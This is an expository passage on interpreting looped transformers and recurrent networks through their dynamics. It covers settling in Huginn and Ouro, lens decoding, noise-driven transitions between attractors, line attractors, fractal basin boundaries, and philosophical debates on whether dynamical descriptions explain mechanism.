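Huang and colleagues measured when each token settles in a small model they built on Huginn's design. They counted a token as settled once the change in its state fell below 2 percent per loop and stayed there. Nearly all tokens settled, half of them by the seventh loop, but the timing varied a good deal within a single text.

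Later tokens often settled before earlier ones, and the correlation between a token's position and its settling time was only 0.14. This is surprising because tokens in these models can't attend to later ones, so an unsettled token can disturb the tokens after it but not those before it. Later tokens can settle first because one that puts little weight on an unsettled token can stay within the 2 percent tolerance while the earlier token is still moving. It can't come exactly to rest until the earlier token does, unless the earlier token's changes have no effect on it.

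Huang and colleagues used a much stricter test and got a different result. They took 304 passages of about 1,500 tokens each and required every token's change per loop to fall below 0.001 percent. About a third of the passages still failed after 1,024 loops, and those that passed typically needed more than a hundred.

The two findings are compatible, because a whole stretch counts as unsettled if even one token in it doesn't settle. If one token in 5,000 never settled, and such tokens occurred independently, about a quarter of stretches of this length would contain one. "The model has settled" can mean that most tokens' states have nearly stopped changing after seven loops, or that all of them have stopped after several hundred. A model that runs for five or even 32 loops settles only in the first sense. It also doesn't settle at a single moment, since each token follows its own path.

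### Deleting the path

If the states are close to fixed points when the loops end, the rest of the computation might need only the end states. Huang and colleagues tested this on attention between tokens. When a token attends to an earlier one, it uses keys and values, which are numbers computed from the earlier token's state. Normally, a token in its third loop uses the keys and values from earlier tokens' third loop. The researchers replaced the keys and values from every loop with those from the final loop.

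The change had little effect on models trained with a varying number of loops. Their perplexity rose by at most 0.85 percent with five loops and by at most 0.11 percent with 16 or 32. But a 1.6-billion-parameter model that was always trained with five loops fell from 50.6 to 21.2 percent accuracy on GSM8K. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier test with the same pattern, in which Huginn's accuracy barely changed and Ouro's collapsed.

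This experiment intervenes on the path by removing the intermediate states of earlier tokens from everything that comes later. In the first group of models, later predictions therefore depend on where an earlier token's state ended up, and how it got there is not an important part of the explanation. In the model with fixed training depth, later tokens also depended on the intermediate states, so an explanation has to include them.

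The end states still take some computation to reach. Huang and colleagues trained a small feedforward network to predict the final states for the prompt directly from the prelude's output. When this network replaced the loops and was followed by one ordinary loop, the largest model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 47.9 to 32.9 percent. With only a single loop on the prompt, accuracy fell to 6.2 percent. The path to the end states is replaceable in principle, as in a deep equilibrium model, but this network did not fully replace it.

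### Can one read the steps of a calculation?

A person working out 2 × 3 + 1 gets 6, then 7. If a looped model reasoned the same way, its state might contain the 6 in early loops and the 7 in later ones. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for such a sequence in Huginn. They told the model to give only the final answer, so that any intermediate result would have to stay in the state.

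The study used two decoders to read the model's state partway through its computation. The *logit lens* applies only the model's last step, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The *coda lens* runs the model's closing layers before that step. After every layer, each lens ranks the possible next tokens as though the model had to answer at that point.

The two decoders often gave different outputs for the same state. After the first layer of the repeated block, the logit lens produced digits, while the coda lens produced general words such as "answer" and "clarification". After the fourth and last layer, the coda lens produced digits, while the logit lens produced unrelated words such as "friendships". As a result, the rank of the eventual answer jumped up and down at regular intervals as the state passed through the layers.

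Cyclic fixed points could explain the rhythm. If each layer leaves the state in a different region, readings taken after different layers will differ in every loop, even when the state has settled into a cycle, so the jumps do not necessarily mean that the model keeps changing its answer. Tracking a provisional answer requires comparing the same layer across loops, with a decoder suited to that layer.

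Lu and colleagues did this for 67 problems that Huginn answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. If the model calculated step by step, the intermediate result should rise in the ranking first and the final result later. Instead, both rose quickly in the first few loops, with the final result generally ahead. Around the sixth loop, they swapped places in most examples. The researchers suggest that the model might be re-evaluating the answer at that point, but leave this open.

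This is weak evidence for hidden steps and only moderate evidence against them. The comparison token was the word "the", which any digit should outrank once the model is predicting a number. A digit with no part in the calculation would have been a better control. The decoders also looked only at the last token of the question, while the model might store the intermediate result at an earlier token or in a form that neither decoder can read. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their tools may have missed something and recommend copying parts of the state from one run into another. If part of the state did contain the 6, replacing that part with its counterpart from a problem whose first step gives 5 should change the answer from 7 to 6.

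Blayney and colleagues obtained a more favourable result with linear probes trained to pick the right answer to a multiple-choice question from the model's state. On Huginn, the probes' accuracy rose markedly over the first ten or so loops and then levelled off, so the loops improve what the state contains, at least for a while. But this improvement doesn't show that the loops carry out a sequence of steps, and a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use, as with the record of broken rules in the Sudoku solver.

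### Which training examples act at which loop?

*Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues, 2026) divides a training example's influence on a prediction among the model's loops.

They build on TracIn, an existing method that compares two gradients. One shows how the training example would change the weights, and the other which weight changes would improve the prediction. If the two point the same way, training on the example helped the prediction. TracIn adds up this agreement over several saved versions of the model, scaled by the learning rate.

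A looped model uses the same weights in every loop, so the gradient for the prediction is a sum with one term per loop. Splitting the sum splits the influence as well:

total influence = I₁ + I₂ + … + I_R

where R is the number of loops and I_r is the part that acts through loop r. The division is exact, apart from a small random error in the compressed version that makes it affordable for large models. It can reveal effects that the total hides. An example that contributes +3 through the early loops and −3 through the late ones has a total influence of zero, though it matters in both places.

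Kaissis and colleagues applied the method to a parity task, to Sudoku and to a language model with 330 million parameters. In the language model, influence grew geometrically from loop to loop. They think this suggests that looped transformers learn to represent their own progress.

A simpler explanation may be enough. In a network that settles, early changes affect the final state less than late ones, as the table for z = 0.5z + x showed. If each loop halved earlier effects, a change made one loop later would have twice the influence, even if the model had no record of how many loops it had run. Comparing how fast disturbances shrink in the model with how fast influence grows would help to tell the two explanations apart.

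The method estimates which training examples shaped the weights that a given loop relies on. It doesn't show what the loop computes, so it doesn't address the question about reasoning steps. The estimate is based on small changes in the weights, so confirming that an example mattered would require retraining the model without it.

### A settled state, a stable answer, a correct answer

Ouro's drift affects its accuracy. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* that Ouro's accuracy on GSM8K peaks after a few loops and then falls. After eight loops, it had dropped 20.5 percent from its peak.

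Their remedy, STARS, adds a penalty to the training loss when the spectral radius of the loop's Jacobian is too large. This Jacobian covers the whole update, including the attention and other nonlinear parts that A leaves out. Finding its eigenvalues for a language model would take far too much computation, so STARS multiplies a vector by the Jacobian once and uses the result to estimate the most the Jacobian can stretch a vector. STARS also varies the number of loops at random during training. With both changes, the drop in accuracy after eight loops shrank to 8.3 percent, and peak accuracy was 4 percent higher.

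Experiments by Yang and colleagues show that a looped model can settle on a wrong answer, although the researchers describe a fixed point as a sign that the model has completed its reasoning. They trained small one-layer models to add four-digit numbers in four loops, and varied where the normalisation was placed. When the normalisation did not rescale the running state, the models stayed accurate for somewhat longer than four loops, but the state then grew and accuracy collapsed. When the normalisation did rescale it, the state stayed bounded and settled, but often at a point that gave the wrong sum. Adding closing layers brought the end states closer together but did not make them more useful.

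They also think of reasoning as a gradual reduction of uncertainty. But Blayney and colleagues found no meaningful drop in next-token uncertainty from one loop to the next in the models they studied.

Three properties therefore need separate checks: whether the state converges, whether the answer stays the same with further loops, and whether the answer is right.

| Case | Does the state converge? | Does the answer hold with more loops? | Is it right? |
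|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn on GSM8K, final answers only | Yes, for nearly all tokens | Accuracy is flat from 32 to 256 loops | About 5% of the time |
| Ouro on GSM8K, beyond its best number of loops | No | No, accuracy falls | Less and less often |
| Small addition models that rescale the running state | Yes | Yes, once the state has settled | Often wrong |
| The maze network that ended in a cycle | No | Almost always | 99.98% of the time |

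Once the state has settled exactly, the answer is fixed, because the readout always turns the same state into the same probabilities. If the state has only nearly settled, the answer may still change, because a change of less than 2 percent in the state can reverse the order of two tokens with almost equal scores. Flat accuracy doesn't prove that individual answers are stable, since gains and losses can cancel in an average, as they could for the Attractor Models.

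When an answer is longer than one token, even a perfectly settled state determines only the next token. The model adds that token to the text and runs its loops again for the one after. Lu and colleagues found that Huginn, run for 64 loops per token, solved 4.7 percent of GSM8K problems when it had to answer immediately and 24.9 percent when it could write out its working. In the second case, much of what leads to the answer is in the written text, which no single settling trajectory contains.

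## What does noise do to the explanation?

Most of the networks described so far are deterministic, so the same input and starting state always produce the same path. The exceptions are Huginn, which starts each run from random numbers, and Hopfield's memory, which updates its units in random order. With this randomness, the same input can lead to different paths and sometimes to different outputs.

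### Where the noise enters

Noise can enter in four places, and each puts a different claim in doubt.

| Noise in | Example | Claim in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The input | Grain in a photograph | The account of one input also holds for inputs that look the same |
| The starting state | Huginn's random start | The input determined the answer |
| The updates | Units that update in random order | The start determined the answer |
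| The measurement | Rounding or recording error | The state was where the record puts it |

In the image classifiers with planted attractors, the input is the starting state, so a noisy input means a noisy start. With input injection, the starting state is separate from the input, which the network receives at every update. A path-independent network reaches the same stable state despite a noisy start, but noise in the input affects every update.

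Noise in the input doesn't make an account of the path false. If a grainy picture of a coat lands in the pullover basin, the path to the pullover point is still a true record of how the network processed that picture. But it would be a mistake to generalise from that path to clean pictures of coats.

Measurement noise does not change the network's behaviour, but it can make claims about that behaviour wrong. In the two-attractor equation dx/dt = x − x³, suppose the true state is 0.1 and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.1. About 16 percent of readings would then be negative, and anyone who relied on one of them would predict that the run ends at −1, when it is certain to end at +1. Researchers can read the state of an artificial network almost exactly, so this problem mainly affects brain recordings and states stored in rounded or compressed form.

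Noise in the updates most weakens the earlier argument that the starting state determines the outcome, as the eight-unit memory illustrates.

### One start, two memories

Let the eight-unit network start from

(+ − + + + − − −)

This state differs from A in units 2 and 5, and from B in units 4 and 7, so it lies halfway between them. Units 1, 3, 6 and 8 have the same signs in both patterns and agree with their fields. The other four units disagree with their fields.

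| Unit | Sign at the start | Field | If this unit flips first, the network settles in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | − | +0.25 | A |
| 4 | + | −0.25 | B |
| 5 | + | −0.25 | A |
| 7 | − | +0.25 | B |

If unit 2 updates first, it becomes positive. Units 4 and 7 then agree with their fields, while the field on unit 5 strengthens from −0.25 to −0.75. Only unit 5 still has to flip, and when it does, the network reaches A. If unit 4 updates first, the same process leads to B, with unit 7 flipping last. In a random order, each of the four units is equally likely to go first, so half of all runs end in A and half in B.

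The energy falls from −1 to −1.5 at the first flip and to −3 at the second, whichever memory the network moves towards, so it doesn't favour either one. *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology* traces retrieval errors to interference between stored patterns that overlap by chance. A and B are orthogonal, so this ambiguity arises without interference.

To explain why the network settled in A rather than B, Lipton would look for a cause that made the difference. The input cannot be that cause, because the same input can also lead to B. The difference came from which unit updated first, and the path records this. The input does explain why the network ended in A or B rather than in one of their mirror images, since units 1, 3, 6 and 8 rule those out. Of the network's 256 starting states, 120 have two possible outcomes and 36 have four.

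A fixed update order removes the randomness. If the units always update in order from 1 to 8, unit 2 comes before 4, 5 and 7, and the network always settles in A. The result is now repeatable, but the input is still no better a reason for it, because only the numbering of the units favors A. *Beyond the Maximum Storage Capacity Limit in Hopfield Recurrent Neural Networks* describes a deterministic Hopfield network, in which each starting state leads to a single outcome, either a steady state or a cycle. If all the units in this example update at once, the result is a cycle in which the four undecided units flip together, then flip back, and the network never reaches either memory.

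Chance can also enter the update of a single unit. *Modeling of a Neural System Based on Statistical Mechanics* treats the usual rule as the zero-temperature case of a probabilistic one. In the standard version, a unit with field h becomes positive with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2h/T)), where T is the temperature. No state is permanent with this kind of noise. When the eight-unit network is in A, every field has size 0.75, and at T = 0.25 a unit takes the sign opposite to its field about once in 400 updates. The network usually repairs the error, but two errors close together can recreate the halfway state above.

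### The chance of ending on the other side

The two-attractor equation allows an exact treatment of both effects, the choice between attractors and the later escape from one. With noise of strength s it becomes

dx = (x − x³)dt + s dW

where dW is a random kick, drawn afresh at each instant from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance dt.

Close to the boundary at 0, x³ is tiny and one can leave it out. What remains grows exponentially, and so does the effect of each kick from the moment it arrives. A kick at time u has t − u units of time in which to grow, so

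x(t) = eᵗ [x(0) + s ∫ e^(−u) dW(u)]

with the integral running from 0 to t. The factor eᵗ is always positive, so the sign of the bracket determines which way the state goes. The kicks are independent, so their variances add up, and the integral of e^(−2u) from zero to infinity is ½. In the long run, the bracket therefore has a normal distribution with mean x(0) and standard deviation s/√2. The chance that it is positive is

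P(+1) ≈ Φ(x(0)√2 / s)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z.

| Start | s = 0.1 | s = 0.3 | s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 92% | 68% | 61% |
| 0.2 | 99.8% | 83% | 71% |

These figures are within about two percentage points of what the full equation gives. Without noise, both starts would lead to +1 every time.

The factor e^(−u) gives early kicks more weight than late ones. Half of the variance comes from the first 0.35 units of time, and 86 percent from the first unit. So the outcome is fixed gradually, but mostly near the beginning, while the state is still close to the boundary.

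Noise gives the path a role that it lacked in the deterministic case, where the starting state already fixed the answer. The same formula now applies at every moment, with the present state in place of x(0). At s = 0.3, a run that starts at 0.1 has a 68 percent chance of ending at +1. If it has reached 0.4 a little later, the chance is 97 percent, and if it has fallen to −0.1, the chance is 32 percent. The starting state alone does not distinguish these runs. Plotting this probability along the path shows when the network became committed to its answer, which the "final decision time" of the spiral classifier did not show.

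### How long a noisy state stays put

After the state reaches +1, the kicks continue, and sooner or later a run of them will carry it back over the boundary. To find out how long this takes, it helps to write the equation as motion in a landscape,

V(x) = −x²/2 + x⁴/4

whose downhill slope is x − x³. The landscape has two valleys of height −¼, at −1 and +1, with a hill of height 0 between them.

Let T(x) be the average time to reach −1 from x. As time passes, the average time remaining must fall at a rate of one, which gives

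(s²/2)T″ + (x − x³)T′ = −1

The solution for a start at +1 is

T = (2/s²) ∫ e^(2V(y)/s²) [∫ e^(−2V(z)/s²) dz] dy

with y running from −1 to 1 and z from y to infinity. When the noise is weak, only two places matter. The outer factor is large only near the hilltop, where V is about −y²/2, so it contributes the area under a bell curve, s√π. The inner factor is large only near the valley at +1, where V is about −¼ + (z − 1)², and it contributes e^(0.5/s²) × s√(π/2). Multiplying the pieces gives

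T ≈ (2π/√2) e^(0.5/s²) ≈ 4.44 e^(0.5/s²)

This is a case of the law that *Kramers' law* (2011) reviews, which gives the average time a randomly kicked particle takes to move from one valley to another. *The Eyring-Kramers law for potentials with nonquadratic saddles* (2008) notes that rigorous proof came long after the formula, and that the proof also shows how the error shrinks as the noise weakens.

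The formula gives a wait of 33 units of time at s = 0.5, about 1,150 at s = 0.3 and 1.2 million at s = 0.2. Numerical integration gives 41 and about 1,260 for the first two, so the formula's values are rather low at these noise levels. These errors are small compared with the effect of the exponential, which makes the wait more than 30,000 times longer when the noise falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

Settling takes only a few units of time. At s = 0.3, someone who reads the state at t = 10 can treat it as settled, because fewer than one run in a hundred will have crossed over since reaching its first valley. At s = 0.5, about one in five will have. After a very long time, the state is equally likely to be in either valley wherever it started, so the starting point no longer explains which valley it is in. An explanation of a noisy network's output therefore has to include when someone read it. Whether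 a state counts as an attractor also becomes a matter of degree. *Generalisation of the Eyring-Kramers transition rate formula to irreversible diffusion processes* (2015) uses the term "metastable" for states where a particle stays for a long time between rare transitions. It also generalises the Eyring-Kramers formula to irreversible processes, which matters for trained networks that have no energy landscape.

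In a network with many units, how long noise takes to move the state from one valley to another depends on the width of the pass between them as well as the height of the hill. According to *Kramers' law*, a broader pass shortens the wait because the state has more ways across.

### From an outcome to a probability

In the noisy equation, the start, the boundary and the noise strength explain why +1 had a 68 percent chance. They don't explain why one run ended at +1 and another at −1, because they were the same in both runs and only the random kicks differed.

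A researcher can explain even a single run of a simulated network. The kicks come from a random-number generator, so anyone who saves its seed can replay the run exactly, remove one kick, and check whether the outcome changes. But this explains only how chance affected that run. The next run will have different kicks, so to understand how the network treats this input, we have to explain the probability of each output.

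With noise, moving the state from 0.4 to −0.1 in the intervention test no longer guarantees that the output reverses, but it lowers the chance of +1 from 97 to 32 percent. Checking this requires repeated runs. With 100 runs, an estimate near 68 percent for the chance of −1 has a standard error of almost 5 points, which is small enough to distinguish it from 50 percent but not from 65.

Noise also makes the loss of information during settling permanent, because running the equation backwards no longer recovers the starting state, even in principle. Without noise, the paths from 0.1 and 0.2 are still 0.002 apart at t = 5. With s = 0.3, the state fluctuates around +1 with a standard deviation of about 0.15, so a difference of 0.002 is not visible in any single run.

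### Classifiers trained with noise

The Florence group, which built the classifiers with planted attractors, added noise to some of them deliberately. Chicchi and colleagues gave every unit of their continuous Hopfield classifier a random kick at each step and multiplied it by

d(x) = tanh[(D₁ × D₂ × … × D_K)^(1/K)]

where K is the number of classes and D_k is the squared distance from the state to the point of class k, divided by the number of units. At a class point one of these distances is zero, so the whole product is zero and the noise vanishes. This allowed the researchers to train with the same loss as before, which asks the state to end exactly at its class point.

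They trained a separate network for each noise strength σ and repeated every experiment five times.

| Noise strength σ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on MNIST | 97.2% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 97.6% | 97.2% |

The best result was about 80 fewer mistakes on the 10,000 test digits. The standard deviation was below 0.1 points, so this gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but it disappears at σ = 1.0. On an easier set of noisy pictures of three letters, every version was at least 99.8 percent accurate.

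Chicchi and colleagues also ran the σ = 1.0 network many times on the same digit and plotted the value of a single unit. The paths started from the same value, spread apart, and then converged on the unit's value in the correct class pattern. The end of the path is repeatable in this network, but a detailed account of how the unit rose and fell along the way would be true of only one run.

The convergence is partly a result of the design. The noise vanishes at the class points, so a state that comes to rest at one cannot escape, even if it is the wrong one, and the waiting times of the last section do not apply. At an unplanned attractor the noise continues and may push the state out. This difference could account for some of the gain in accuracy, but the published comparison can't show whether it does, because the noise also changed what each network learned.

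The networks trained with noise were more accurate on corrupted images, and their accuracy rose with the strength of the training noise. The paper calls the corruptions "random adversarial attacks", but one replaces a share of the pixels with random values and the other adds a random value to every pixel, whereas an adversary would normally search for the change that does the most harm. Such a targeted change is much more dangerous in a space of many dimensions, because a random push of a given length moves a 784-pixel image along any particular direction by only about 1/28 of that length (28 is the square root of 784). A network can therefore withstand large random corruption and still have a basin boundary very close by in a direction that the corruption almost never takes.

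Gagliani and colleagues left the noise on everywhere. The state then never comes to rest, and each class point becomes the centre of a cloud of states. For weak noise the cloud is Gaussian, and its covariance matrix Σ satisfies

JΣ + ΣJᵀ + GGᵀ = 0

where J is the Jacobian at the class point and G describes how strong the noise is and how it is correlated between units. In the two-attractor equation, J is −2 at +1 and G is s, so the variance is s²/4. That is where the standard deviation of 0.15 for s = 0.3 came from.

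The formula describes the bottom of a valley, so it can badly underestimate how often the state reaches the boundary. At s = 0.3, the Gaussian makes a state at 0 about four billion times less likely than one at +1. In the full equation, it is only about 260 times less likely, because the real valley flattens out towards the hilltop while the valley implied by the Gaussian keeps getting steeper. The state may therefore still cross occasionally between two class clouds that look completely separate.

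Gagliani and colleagues trained their networks on clean digits and tested them on corrupted ones. In one version, the network also learned the noise matrix G, with a penalty to stop it from reducing the noise to zero.

| Test images | No noise in training | Fixed noise (strength 0.1) | Learned noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.6% | 98.7% | 99.1% |
| Moderate Gaussian noise | 28.0% | 50.4% | 80.0% |
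| Strong Gaussian noise | 16.3% | 30.7% | 51.0% |
| Impulse noise | 60.4% | 80.6% | 94.4% |
| Fog | 24.5% | 30.5% | 54.2% |
| Motion blur | 82.8% | 82.2% | 84.8% |

Training with noise helped a great deal against noisy pixels but hardly at all against motion blur. On clean digits, the effect of fixed noise was smaller than the variation between training runs.

To classify an image, Gagliani and colleagues average the late part of the path and choose the nearest class point. They argue that this average matches the path without noise, and report that a trained network performs exactly as well when they switch the noise off during testing. The improvement must then lie in the weights, because training with noise produced basins that tolerate disturbance.

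This helps explanation, because researchers can switch the noise off and study a deterministic path in the improved network. However, an image that starts near a boundary might still receive different labels with and without noise.

### When a line attractor breaks

In the sentiment networks, the output is read from the position along the line attractor, where random disturbances add up just as evidence does. If every word added a random error of about 0.01 along the line, the total error after 175 words would typically be about 0.13, since independent errors grow with the square root of their number. In a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.5, the typical total error would never exceed about 0.012.

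A more basic problem is that almost any change to the weights destroys the line. Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, show this with two units that inhibit each other:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + max(0, 1 − x₂)

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + max(0, 1 − x₁)

Every state on the segment x₁ + x₂ = 1 between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is a fixed point. The sum x₁ + x₂ returns to 1 quickly (eigenvalue −2), while the difference x₁ − x₂ stays wherever it is (eigenvalue 0).

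If we weaken the inhibition by one percent, so that each unit subtracts 0.99 times the other, the difference shrinks at a rate of 0.01 and every path eventually ends at a single stable point in the middle. If we strengthen it by one percent instead, the difference grows at the same rate until the state reaches one of two stable points at the ends. The three networks would look very different if we compared only their attractors, because the original has a continuum of stable states, the weakened one has a single stable state and the strengthened one has two.

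Over a short task they behave almost identically. With the weaker inhibition, the stored difference takes 69 units of time to halve, and after ten units the state has moved by at most a twentieth of the length of the line. Ságodi and colleagues use a known theorem to show that this holds generally. If the state quickly returns to the line when pushed off it, any small enough change to the dynamics still leaves a nearby curve that attracts the state and along which the state moves slowly. After time t, the error averaged over all stored values is at most t times the highest speed along the curve.

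Larger circuits behave the same way. In a six-unit model of how a fruit fly keeps track of its heading, the attractor is a ring rather than a line. When the researchers made small random changes to the model's weights, the ring broke up into 2 to 12 separate fixed points, but a closed curve joining them survived.

Ságodi and colleagues then trained several kinds of recurrent networks to remember an angle, either by adding up turns or by holding the position of a target. All the solutions contained a slow closed curve, most often with stable points and saddles alternating along it. On the turning task, networks with different numbers of fixed points could be equally accurate over the 256 steps they were trained on. When the networks ran much longer, their errors differed widely, and networks with more fixed points generally retained the angle better.

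The right explanation of a network's answer therefore depends on the timescale. During the task, the slow curve explains why the network remembers, and the number of stable points on it is irrelevant. Over much longer periods, those stable points determine what the network remembers, and its original position matters only by affecting which one it drifts to. This supports the account of the sentiment networks whether or not their slow points formed a true line, because the total drift over an average review was negligible.

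The researchers added noise to the network's state during training, which favours solutions that pull the state back to a curve. They note that their theory doesn't rule out other solutions far from any continuous attractor.

### Boundaries too intricate to locate

In the examples so far, a small error matters only near the boundary, and most starting states are not near it. But some boundaries are so intricate that a small error can matter for many starting states.

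*On the approximation of basins of attraction using deep neural networks* (Shena, Kaloudis and colleagues, 2021) studies the Lorenz system, three equations that describe convection in a heated layer of fluid. The system has two stable fixed points when its parameter r is between 1 and 24.74. Above about 13.9, many paths wander chaotically before they settle at one of these points, and parts of the boundary between the two basins become fractal, with the basins interleaved at ever finer scales.

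The researchers trained a neural network to predict from the starting state which point the system would reach. On one slice through the space, it was right for 97 percent of starts at r = 12 and r = 16, but for only 88 percent at r = 20. To measure the complexity of the basins themselves, they divided the space into boxes and ran the system from 25 starts in each. A box contributes

−Σ p log p

where p is the share of its starts that reach each attractor. The contribution is zero if all 25 agree, and 0.69 if they split evenly. The average over all boxes is the *basin entropy*, and as it rose, accuracy fell almost in a straight line.

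Part of the drop might reflect the limits of one predictor and its training data. Shena and colleagues think a larger network would predict little better, because the obstacle is the system itself. Suppose an error of size e could change the outcome for a share of starts proportional to eᵃ. For a smooth boundary, a is 1, so measuring ten times more precisely makes the uncertain share ten times smaller. If a fractal boundary has a = 0.1, the same improvement reduces that share by only about a fifth.

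The Lorenz system is deterministic, so its starting state fixes which of the two points it reaches, and it reaches a point because it started in that point's basin. But in a fractal region this explains very little, because a state that differs only in the tenth decimal place may belong to the other basin, and no describable feature of the start accounts for the difference. Some puzzle solvers are sensitive to relabelled digits, which raises the same worry but doesn't show that their basin boundaries are fractal. Measuring basin entropy on realistic inputs would be one way to test whether they are.

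### What one can still measure

The average of many noisy runs can be a path that the network never takes. In the noisy equation with x(0) = 0.1 and s = 0.3, about two-thirds of the runs end near +1 and the rest near −1. Their average settles at about 0.35, which is neither an attractor nor a likely state. Averaging to remove the noise works if all the runs end in the same basin. If they don't, one has to sort them by outcome first and report how often each outcome occurred.

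The distance to the boundary is still meaningful and doesn't require many noisy runs, if one can find the boundary. Dabholkar and Barak (2025), in *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions*, offer a method based on the fact that paths take longer to settle the closer they start to it. For the equation without noise, they use the function

ψ(x) = x / √|1 − x²|

The function ψ is zero at the boundary and grows in proportion to eᵗ along any path. A state that starts ten times closer to the boundary therefore takes about 2.3 more units of time to reach the same place. Nobody can write down a formula for ψ in a larger network, so Dabholkar and Barak train a second neural network to find a function that grows at a constant exponential rate along every path and equals zero at the boundary.

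They tested the method on a 64-unit recurrent network that stores one bit. To check it, they drew many random curves between the network's two attractors and ran the network from 100 points on each curve to find where the outcome changed. The learned function crossed zero at nearly the same places. They then searched for the nearest state at which the function was zero. Reaching that state took a smaller push than reaching any of the crossings found on the curves or on the straight line towards the other attractor. In a three-unit network that stores two bits, a push of fixed size changed the outcome when aimed at the boundary but not when aimed at the other attractor.

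This partly solves the problem with the rival test, which seemed practical in a large network only along a few chosen directions. It also confirms that the distance to a rival attractor is a poor guide to how close the rival answer was. But the method needs the update rule at every point of the space, and a function that fits well may not put the boundary in exactly the right place. Some solutions are zero throughout a basin, so Dabholkar and Barak add a penalty to discourage them. They also train several functions when there are several boundaries.

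The probability that the state crosses the boundary depends on the noise as well as the distance. A start at 0.1 is safe when s = 0.01 but at risk when s = 0.3. With many units, the direction of the noise also matters. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, the state is usually most likely to cross at the nearest part of the boundary. If it is concentrated in a few directions, as the learned noise of Gagliani and colleagues can be, the state may be more likely to cross at a point further away.

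## Does a description of the dynamics give the mechanism?

Suppose an analyst finds all of a network's attractors and the boundaries between their basins, and correctly predicts which attractor each input leads to. This description is true, unlike the story about the disk's planned attractor in the third section, and it could pass the four tests for a path. But the analyst could have produced it by running the network without looking at the weights, and a second network with quite different weights might fit it equally well. Philosophers of neuroscience have argued since the 1990s about whether such a description explains a system's behaviour or only summarises it.

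### Steam engines, fingers and neurons

Tim van Gelder's *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995) compares two devices that keep a steam engine at constant speed. One measures the speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates a correction and adjusts the valve. In the other, James Watt's centrifugal governor, the engine turns a spindle with two weighted arms, which swing outwards and close the valve as the engine speeds up. The arms and the engine influence each other continuously, without any measuring or calculating. Van Gelder argues that differential equations explain such a device better than talk of measurements and calculations, and that cognition might work the same way.

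A model of finger movements later became a standard test case. People who wag both index fingers slowly can move them either in step or in opposition, but as they speed up, the opposed movement gives way to moving in step. Haken, Kelso and Bunz (1985) described the phase difference φ between the fingers with one equation:

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

Moving the fingers in step (φ = 0) is always stable, but moving them in opposition (φ = 180°) is stable only while b/a is above ¼, and this ratio falls as the fingers speed up. Chemero and Silberstein (2008), in *After the Philosophy of Mind*, defend explanations of this kind. They hold that a model explains a behaviour if it describes it accurately and predicts what would have happened in other conditions.

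Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, object that the finger equation predicts the switch without identifying what produces it. None of φ, a and b stands for a part of the nervous system. They argue that the variables of an explanatory model must correspond to parts, activities or organisation of the mechanism, and the dependencies between variables must correspond to causal relations between parts, although the model may leave out detail.

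Ross (2015) replies in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience* that this rule excludes explanations of why different mechanisms behave alike. Many neurons with different ion channels can fire arbitrarily slowly when their input barely exceeds threshold. Mathematicians can reduce detailed models of these neurons to the same one-variable equation. In that equation, a vanished fixed point leaves a ghost, like the one in the one-unit network, and the neuron's state slows down near it before each spike. If the excess input falls to a quarter, the wait doubles. A list of one neuron's channels would not explain why neurons with other channels fire in the same way.

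In *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, the philosopher William Bechtel argues that the explanations many dynamical models offer are compatible with the usual kind in cognitive science and may be an important supplement to it.

### When every weight is known

In an artificial network, the complete update rule automatically meets Kaplan and Craver's requirement, since every variable is a unit and every weight is a causal connection. But someone can have all the weights without understanding what they do. *Inferring circuit mechanisms from sparse neural recording and global perturbation* makes the point that even someone who knew every connection in a brain circuit and its strength would need a model of the dynamics to find out whether the connections are strong enough to produce the observed activity.

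A reduced description, such as "the network stores a running total as a position on a line", is a difficult case. No single unit holds that position, which is a weighted sum over many units. Chemero and Silberstein would probably accept the description as an explanation once it predicted the network's behaviour in new conditions. Kaplan and Craver would also want to know which units and weights keep the position steady. Ross could use the description to explain why networks with different weights perform the same task, provided they all store the total as a position on a line.

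These demands conflict less than they appear to, because they apply to different questions. Someone who wants to repair a particular network needs Kaplan and Craver's kind of answer. But a complete list of one network's weights would not explain why every network trained on a task ends up with a line attractor, and that question needs Ross's kind of answer.

### Thousands of networks on the same tasks

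Whether differently built networks share the same dynamics is an empirical question. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks. These covered every combination of four kinds of recurrent network, two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of weight penalty, with 30 random seeds for each combination.

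They compared the networks' *geometry* by asking whether a linear transformation can align one network's states with another's. They also compared the networks' *topology*, which consists of the fixed points, their stability and the routes between them.

| Task | What largely agreed | What differed |
|---|---|---|
| Store three bits | Eight stable points, with saddles between them | Geometry |
| Produce a sine wave of a given frequency | One fixed point per frequency, around which the state oscillates | Geometry, and slightly the frequency near the fixed point |
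| Add up one noisy input and ignore another | An approximate line attractor | Geometry, and the number of directions that store the total |

Comparing the geometry of networks' states sometimes gave misleading results. On the adding task, a trained network's states could resemble those of an untrained network with the same activation function more than those of a trained network with a different activation function. So a high similarity score does not necessarily mean that two networks solve a task in the same way.

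The agreement in topology supports Ross, though the task accounts for some of it. A network that has to hold any combination of three bits without further input needs at least eight lasting states. The researchers also had to discard networks with an unusual number of fixed points, because their method can compare only networks that have the same number. The discarded networks were less than 10 percent of the total, but they were exactly the ones whose topology differed from the rest.

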